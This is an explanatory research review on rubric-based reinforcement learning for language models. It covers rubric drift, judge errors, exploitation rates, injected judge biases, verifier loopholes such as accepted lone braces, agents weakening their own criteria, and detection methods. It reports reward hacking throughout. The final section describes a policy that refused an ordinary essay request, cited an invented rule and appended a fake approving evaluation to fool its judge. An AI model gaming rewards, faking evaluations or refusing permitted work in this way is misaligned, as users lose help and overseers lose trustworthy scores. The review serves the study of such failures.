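### An anchor in prepared rubrics

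The other project, *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used prepared rubrics to keep the rubric writer from drifting. The writer's reward had four equal parts. It earned more if its rubric separated the current answers, if the criteria differed from one another, and if the rubric resembled the prepared one for that question. For the fourth part, the policy revised its answers using the new rubric, and the writer was rewarded by how much their scores on the prepared rubric improved.

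In a second version, the writer had no prepared rubric to match, and its reward was instead how much answers' scores on its own rubric rose after revision. This reward favors criteria that target easily fixed faults. "Recommends seeing a doctor" is ideal, because an answer without that advice fails and a revised answer can add it in one sentence.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. All the training runs used medical questions and started from the same fine-tuned model. The first two benchmarks are medical, and the other two test general conversation and instruction following. Online Rubrics is a competing method, discussed below.

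| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.75 | 45.67 | 6.44 | 38.76 |
| Prepared rubrics, fixed | 27.75 | 42.16 | 4.01 | 32.50 |
| Online Rubrics | 8.04 | 38.66 | 4.33 | 23.66 |
| Self-written, with anchor | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.11 | 53.92 |
| Self-written, no anchor | 34.00 | 41.70 | 4.84 | 34.47 |

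Without the anchor, the policy kept about 80% of its gain on HealthBench Hard, whose questions come from the same family as the training data, but it scored below the starting model on the other three benchmarks. The unanchored writer also became unusually good at judging safety questions, and Ding and colleagues think its criteria drifted towards the safety concerns common in medical data.

The comparison probably overstates the anchor's effect, because the second version also changed the reward for revisions. Training directly on the prepared rubrics lowered the same three scores, so those rubrics weren't sufficient alone. The approach that worked used a rubric writer that could adapt but stayed close to a prepared standard. In five further tests, each removing one or more of the four rewards, the HealthBench Hard score fell to between 29.14 and 34.45.

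These results need confirmation because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge in both training and evaluation. If the writer learned criteria that suit this judge's weaknesses, those criteria could appear as progress in the evaluation.

### Updating a rubric to catch new faults

A research report can fail in more ways than a short answer, so a rubric for research agents is especially likely to become outdated. Developers can fix a rubric before training, but they can't foresee every fault the policy will develop. DR Tulu, a research agent from 2025, addresses this by updating its rubrics during training. According to Guan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current answers and the existing criteria, then proposes new criteria, which go into a pool. The system then removes criteria that don't help distinguish between the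 answers.

The rubric writer needs to see the policy's current answers. From the question about the web server alone, it can't tell that the policy has started to invent log files. If it sees one answer that cites a real log and another that cites an invented one, it can add a criterion that sources must exist.

Guan and colleagues tried this way of writing rubrics on medical questions, without DR Tulu's training in search and citation. HealthBench scores were 39.53 when an untrained 8B model wrote the new criteria, 42.25 when GPT-4.1 did, and 45.13 when an 8B model they had trained for the task did. The trained model also had the validity check and the agreement reward, so its higher score doesn't show that a model writes better rubrics for itself than a stronger outside model would.

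Li and colleagues tested their trained rubric writer, which had never trained on research tasks, on pairs of answers from DR Tulu models. They measured how often its rubrics ranked a pair in the same order as rubrics written by human experts. The two agreed on 58.4% of pairs from HealthBench and 59.3% from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. GPT-4.1's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 52.5% and 51.0%, hardly better than guessing. The small judge applied both sets of generated rubrics, which may have lowered the scores.

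Online Rubrics Elicitation, also from 2025, has an outside model compare pairs of answers and turn the differences into new criteria. Ding and colleagues used it as a baseline, and its results varied with model size. With the 4B model, the HealthBench Hard score fell far below the starting point (see table). With the 8B model, it reached 37.74, close to the 38.33 from fixed rubrics prepared in advance. The 4B collapse comes from a single run by a competing team, so it may reflect their setup more than the method.

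Criteria drawn from the policy's own answers can also carry over its errors. One of Guan and colleagues' examples illustrates how this could happen. A user asked how to store insulin, and the base rubric listed the general limit for opened insulin at room temperature as 28 days. One of the policy's answers included the longer limit for insulin degludec, 56 days, and the rubric writer then added a criterion that rewards this kind of detail, with the 56 days as an example. The new criterion improved on the old one, but if the answer had given a wrong number, the same process could have turned the error into a standard for later answers. The validity check might not catch such an error, because the checker is a copy of the starting model and can't consult outside sources.

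### Agents that set their own bar during a task

The writers described above were trained over many steps with a reward that shaped their criteria. An agent in a work loop normally keeps the same weights between rounds, so it can't learn a strategy such as EvoLM's this way. It can still choose criteria that its draft already meets, or weaken one that it keeps failing. If the loop ends when all criteria pass, changing a criterion may take less work than finding the cause of the server failure.

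Trail of Bits has Codex tighten its draft goal before a run as a precaution, but this doesn't show how often an agent would otherwise lower its standard. None of the training experiments measured that either, so there is better evidence for how this drift happens than for how often it does.

Developers could measure this drift by saving the rubric before the agent starts work and having an independent judge score the result against both the original and final versions. If a report on an apparent web server outage meets 95% of the final rubric but only 60% of the original, the changes to the rubric account for the difference. Someone would still have to read those changes, because an agent can have a good reason to revise a criterion. For example, "states why the server went down" is the wrong requirement if the agent discovers that the server never went down and only the monitoring failed.

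## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Training can raise the score without improving the answers, even when the rubric stays fixed and a separate model applies it. In a study published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a score increase reflects better answers, and separated judges' errors from gaps in the rubric.

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, a judge checked each answer against every criterion, and GRPO updated the policy. The researchers trained the policy on each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B, keeping all other training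 settings the same.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. To compare the two training judges, the researchers first had them grade the untrained policy's answers and checked their verdicts against the panel's majority vote.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
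|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all criteria, so they aren't comparable to the false-positive rates in the self-preference studies, which count only criteria that an answer fails. The stronger judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

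### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the current policy answer 300 test questions. They then looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects, weighted by the criteria's importance:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

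Suppose the training judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight, and all three panel judges reject 39 of them. The rate is then 39%. It stays at 39% even if two of the three judges reject another 10, because only criteria that all three reject are counted as rejected.

*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. It measures how much wrong credit a policy has accumulated, while the exploitation rate shows what recent training has added.

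| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about 65% of new credits were for criteria that no panel judge considered met. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

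The starting rate of 39% doesn't show that the policy had already learned to exploit the judge. Judges make some random errors, and a criterion wrongly credited for the first time counts as a new credit even if the answer hasn't improved. The rise is stronger evidence, but the policy may have run out of real improvements without errors becoming more frequent. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and a later checkpoint also has 39 wrong ones but only 21 correct ones, the rate rises to 65%.

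The panel's scores suggest that this was at least part of what happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the panel's score for the medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o mini's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

The researchers also tested both medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 21.4 out of 100. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450. The researchers report that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their published scores is about 19%. That policy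 still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, so training against a weak judge was a net improvement on this benchmark.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel is also made up of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy at identifying passes and at identifying fails. A perfect score is 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

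The stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members, so when the panel rejects a credit that gpt-oss-120B gave, human experts might agree with either. This makes the 15–28% rates for gpt-oss-120B hard to interpret. The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the panel has to be unanimous, but all three models may make the same mistake.

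Judges are also least reliable on disputed criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, cites a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rise from 39% to 65% because the same panel found no such rise when gpt-oss-120B was the training judge, with the same questions and rubrics. But the experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, so their labels don't show how well the panel grades the unusual answers that a policy produces late in training.

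### Three judging errors

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, credits that the entire panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described in one sentence what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The web server question can illustrate all three.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, even though the grading instructions explicitly required the answer to meet every part. For example, if the criterion is "states that a full disk caused the crash and explains what filled it", the judge passes an answer that identifies the full disk as the cause but doesn't explain what filled it.

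In 34.6% of these cases, the judge inferred something that the answer did not say. For example, an answer might recommend copying the temporary logs before a restart when the criterion is "warns that a restart deletes the temporary logs". A reader could guess the reason for the advice, and the judge credits the answer as if it had given the warning.

In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related topic or idea in place of the exact claim. For example, the criterion might be "states that memory use rose steadily before the crash", and the judge might accept an answer that advises the user to monitor memory but doesn't describe what happened that night.

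All three errors give credit to answers that only come close to meeting a criterion. A policy can earn this credit by mentioning many relevant things, which is easier than working out the cause of the crash.

The mix of errors barely changed during training. gpt-oss-120B made only about a seventh as many errors, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in how models apply rubrics. But the same two models described and sorted every error, so some of the similarity may come from how they did so. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also objects that the study doesn't explain what causes these weaknesses. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a more direct test, removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still credits the criterion.

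### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

The researchers looked for gaps in the rubric itself by comparing the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The three panel models chose the better answer to each question with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

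Both methods picked a winner on 432 questions. On 304 of them (70%), the rubric-based judges chose the trained model while the rubric-free judges chose the untrained one. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
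| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three models also preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of the questions. The other runs showed the same pattern. Overall quality fell most with the weak judge (2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science) and least in the science run with the stronger judge (0.31 points). Even in that run, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

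The rubric-free judges had their own criteria, though. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their correctness scale was also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and gets a 5, while an equally reliable answer with 60 claims contains three and gets a 3.

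During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which probably explains part of the lower correctness rating. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false showed no clear relationship to how many of those criteria they met. A lower rating is still reasonable, because three false statements can harm a patient more than one, but it doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims had become false. No people compared the two sets of answers, so it's unclear how much a patient or doctor would mind the extra length.

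The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. The rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 407 of 718 comparisons without a tie, or 57%, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. But the model never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so the rubrics can't explain the judges' weaker preference. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions were shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

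### What the rubrics paid for

According to the study, the reversal happens because the rubrics mostly reward answers for containing things. A presence criterion requires some content or feature, such as "states the cause" or "uses headings". An absence criterion requires avoiding a fault, as in "contains no false statements". Absence criteria can have positive weights, as they did here, because an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault.

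A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions into presence and absence criteria. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The final policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6% before training. The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

At these weights, the gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to a 100-point score. The untrained model had earned only about 4.4 points by avoiding faults, so the trained model could have violated every absence criterion and still scored about 9 points higher. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every possible fault.

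The policy improved most on criteria that are easy to meet. The share of safety disclaimers that it included, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Mentions of required topics rose from 35.0% to 58.4%. Specific factual statements, which carried about half of the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

The researchers compared answers to the same question at eight points in training to see whether longer answers met more presence criteria. Pooling all the questions would have been misleading because answers to hard questions tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. Within questions, answer length had a correlation of 0.53 with presence criteria met and about zero with absence criteria met.

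This doesn't establish that the presence criteria caused the decline. Training may have made answers longer for another reason, and longer answers naturally mention more of what a rubric asks for. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it by changing the weights. They also ran each setting only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation from the choice of questions but not variation between training runs.

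### What other teams found

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same policy on the same medical data, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. When GPT-5.4 compared the results using the same rubric-free instructions, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one on only 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. The average medical answer had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

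One user asked whether allergies can cause a cough and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model gave a reasonable answer, wished the user well and signed off as Qwen. It then kept adding sections that repeated most of the first answer, signed off twice more, and recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times before the text broke off.

Ryu and colleagues also tested the explanation based on weights by having a model raise the weights of the absence criteria and then repeating the training. The trained model's win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and its answers were still more than 9,000 characters long, so the small weight of absence criteria can't be the whole explanation. Raising the weights probably helped little because few of the existing criteria concern padding or repetition, and a higher weight on a criterion about, say, eligibility rules doesn't shorten an answer.

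*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) confirms the decline in medicine with newer models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) and three training runs per setting. The 4B model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

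Blind comparisons without a rubric show that the result depends on the subject. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained 4B model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training seems to have worked well. On science tasks, the judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same policies. Judgments made without a rubric can therefore depend on which model is the judge, so agreement between judges from several model families, as in the Scale AI study, is stronger evidence than a single judge's preference.

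*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes the cause of the decline, attributing it mostly to adding up the criteria. A weighted sum lets an answer that misses the crucial advice make up the points with minor details. To test the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, since no criterion ruled it out.

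These edits are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. They support both explanations. The reward for naming an item and the tiny penalty for deleting key advice fit the criticism of weighted sums, while the lack of a penalty for a needless test is a gap in the rubric.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This raised the policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score, the policy scored 36.7. Changing the weights produced a score of 25.3, and a lower length limit, which made answers 42% shorter, raised the score only to 27.1.

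The weighted sum therefore accounts for part of the loss, but these two changes recovered only about a third of the 28 points. The rest may come from qualities the criteria never mention, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. Shortening the answers had little effect, which also suggests that length is mostly a symptom, since a policy can still fill a shorter answer with the wrong things.

### When to stop training

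Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's writing without the rubric has come to resemble its writing with the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then took the rubric away and calculated how probable the policy found those same answers. The gap is

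$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

where $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same average without it. The answers are normally more probable with the rubric that guided them, so the gap is below zero. Suppose the averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is −0.30. If training raises the second average to −0.65, the gap shrinks to −0.15, and the policy has become more likely to write such answers unprompted.

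In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again. It was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

Stopping there would have avoided most of the late decline, but that decline was small. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's score would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

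The signal is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the medical rubric in its instructions, so it could already do most of what the rubric required when told what that was. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Longer answers don't explain the signal. Medical answers grew more with the weak judge (4.1 times as long) than with the stronger one (2.8 times), but the gap kept closing only with the stronger judge.

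*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses this difference to train the policy to answer without the rubric as it would if it had the rubric. This method needs no judge. It was competitive with GRPO training across four models and two subjects, and GRPO did better only with a more expensive judge.

The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that same rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing through the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training. By then, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of the questions.

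## Which judge weaknesses does training find, and does a better judge prevent it?

A real judge has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by adding one known bias to a judge. In its training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and another checks only for the biased feature. The policy's reward is

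$$\text{reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an answer to the web server question has a clean score of 0.4. If the bias favours self-praise and the answer also commends its own thoroughness, the reward is 0.9. The researchers record both parts, so they can see when the reward grows through the bonus alone.

The researchers tested four biases in the judge: a lexical bias towards particular words or phrases, a tone bias towards good wishes to the user, a self-praise bias towards answers that praise themselves, and a format bias towards a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (for instruction following) and HealthBench, making eight settings. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

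The policy exploited the bias in six settings, but not the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced those features on those tasks. The researchers date the onset of hacking to the step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

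| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### Why some biases take longer to find

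The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the biased feature tends to appear in good answers or bad ones:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers}}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, and 33 of 100 unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) and 33 to 67 (0.49), so the odds ratio is about 0.5. Training towards better answers makes self-praise rarer, which gives the policy fewer chances to receive the bonus. A ratio above 1 means the feature appears more often in successful answers, so training on the clean score alone already makes it more common.

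The researchers calculated the ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. On each dataset, the higher a bias's ratio, the earlier its onset. They conclude that biases which accompany good answers are found sooner. The numbers support a narrower claim, because the highest ratio is only 1.09. The features the policy exploited early had almost no link with success, while self-praise, which it exploited late, was more common in failed answers. There were also only six runs, and the biases differ in other ways, such as how often the untrained policy produces them.

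Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The exception was the format bias: the share of answers with the required layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three features in 95% to 100%. A small policy may therefore exploit a weakness slowly because it has trouble producing what the judge rewards, and a stronger policy might not have that trouble.

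Some of the biases did serious damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training on the clean score raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The models trained with the tone and lexical bonuses scored 43.2 and 44.4, so they missed most of the gain from clean training but did no worse than the untrained model.

A general benchmark can miss this damage. On VerInstruct, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, by 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits.

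### Finding the onset in a training log

In practice, developers have no clean score to compare with the reward, so the researchers built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log, using only the prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards at each step. The agent compares early answers with late ones and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference. It then writes code to count how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down the step where it becomes common.

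On the six runs with hacking, the best version of the agent gave onset estimates that were off from the reference by 120 steps in total. The format bias accounted for 82 of those steps, but its onset was gradual and the agent's estimate still fell within the range in the table. Claude Code running the same underlying model was off by 198 steps. A simpler monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 steps in isolation found no hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with good wishes looks harmless, so the pattern is visible only when nearly every answer ends that way.

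All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, but real judges may have several that a policy exploits together.

The added biases also differ from natural ones in size and consistency. The bonus is as large as the clean score that counts as success, and the biased judge awards it whenever it detects the feature. A real judge's preference for headings may be much weaker, and may depend on the topic or the length of the answer. CHERRL can therefore show how a policy exploits a weakness that reliably gives a large bonus, but not how many natural weaknesses raise the score enough for a policy to find them. The clean score also comes from a language model, and this design cannot detect that model's own biases.

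### Flaws that the judge already has

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied natural flaws in judges that check a policy's answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The researchers tested seven judges on 14 such patterns and asked which pattern a policy would exploit first.

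A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates by the number of answers in a training step, which was 256 in their runs:

$$\text{exposure}=256\times\text{rate of producing the pattern}\times\text{rate of accepting it}$$

Suppose the policy writes an empty claim of correctness in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. The exposure is about 6.1 rewarded answers per step. If the policy writes a lone brace in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 2.3. The policy should exploit the empty claim first, even though the judge accepts the brace at a higher rate.

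The researchers ran 36 main training runs with a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and saw exploitation in 12. As predicted, the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. High acceptance can still matter later in training. In three of four further runs where the most accepted pattern had lost at first, it had taken over by the end, because once nearly every answer uses the leading pattern, only one with a higher success rate can displace it.

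*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly concludes that training exploits a checker that is too optimistic about behaviour the policy can reach. In one example, a policy had to name the features behind a decision. Three features determined the decision, but the policy named eight, so its list was trivially sufficient.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy usually got wrong. GRPO gives a trick an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only accepted answer in a group of eight, but only +0.58 if it is one of six accepted answers. A judge's rare mistakes therefore do the most harm on hard questions, which are also the ones on which a developer most wants the policy to improve.

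A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with extra training in checking answers. Before the policy's training began, it was more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The extra training had improved its verdicts on ordinary answers but raised the share of problems on which it accepted a lone brace from 13% to 63%. Newer and larger judges can have this weakness too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected almost all of the patterns but accepted the brace on 84.7% of problems.

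These policies needed help to find the flaws. The untrained policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and policies trained without help in three control runs exploited none. The researchers therefore put the patterns into the policy's earlier training examples. In the main runs they replaced about a quarter of the examples, which is unrealistic, but in six later runs they replaced less than 4% and still predicted every outcome correctly. The study explains which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often a policy would find one without help.

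### One run in sixteen

A policy sometimes finds a judge's flaw without help. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case from 16 training runs, which paired each of four models with each of four mixtures of tasks. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a different set of questions, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

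The model had learned a layout with headings, bullet points and a section of invented background labelled "Key context". In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer, slightly fewer than before training. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so much lower than the peak of the training curve. When Su repeated the grading five times, GPT-4o gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade every time, so the errors weren't random.

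To test the layout's effect, Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then grade them again. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The post doesn't rule out that the reformatting also corrected a few answers. But this judge was given the correct answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it passed so many wrong ones.

Su then replaced the long grading instructions with five lines telling the judge to check only whether two answers mean the same thing, and saw no more hacking in many later runs. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because 11 of the 12 runs that trained against the old instructions were also normal. By contrast, *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to work through long texts, reports frequent hacking of its judge in early experiments. It now screens answers for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length before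 they reach the judge.

A reward can also favour a shortcut even when the checker makes no obvious mistake. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. The reward depended on whether the documents supported each sentence. A copied sentence is almost certain to be supported, and the checker found sentences in the model's own words unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Training therefore taught the models to copy.

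Penalties caused new problems. Penalising the policy for straying from its starting point left copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. When copying was penalised directly, the policy declined to answer most questions. These methods all raised the reward, yet two judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the results to the untrained model. Giving credit only for sentences that the model had written itself worked better, and the judges rated its answers about as highly as the untrained model's.

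### Judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before giving a verdict, and usually does better on tests of judging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) asked whether such judges also stay reliable when a policy trains against them. They chose gpt-oss-120B as their "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. They then used these smaller models as judges to train three policies, and the gold-standard judge graded the results.

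Ordinary judges, which give a score without reasoning, failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies earned nearly full marks from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a rubric written by the gold-standard judge.

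The table shows how closely some of these judges agreed with the gold-standard judge before policy training, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Policies' gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and reward | 86.0 | Never became high |
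| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it got high gold-standard scores. A developer choosing a judge by agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, which failed.

The high scores were misleading. The researchers read the outputs of the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that a rule forbade such essays. It then added text that looked like the end of the answer, followed by an apparent evaluation that justified the refusal with an invented rule and approved of it. The policy used this strategy consistently across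 100 examples. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the pattern did not stop the strategy from working.

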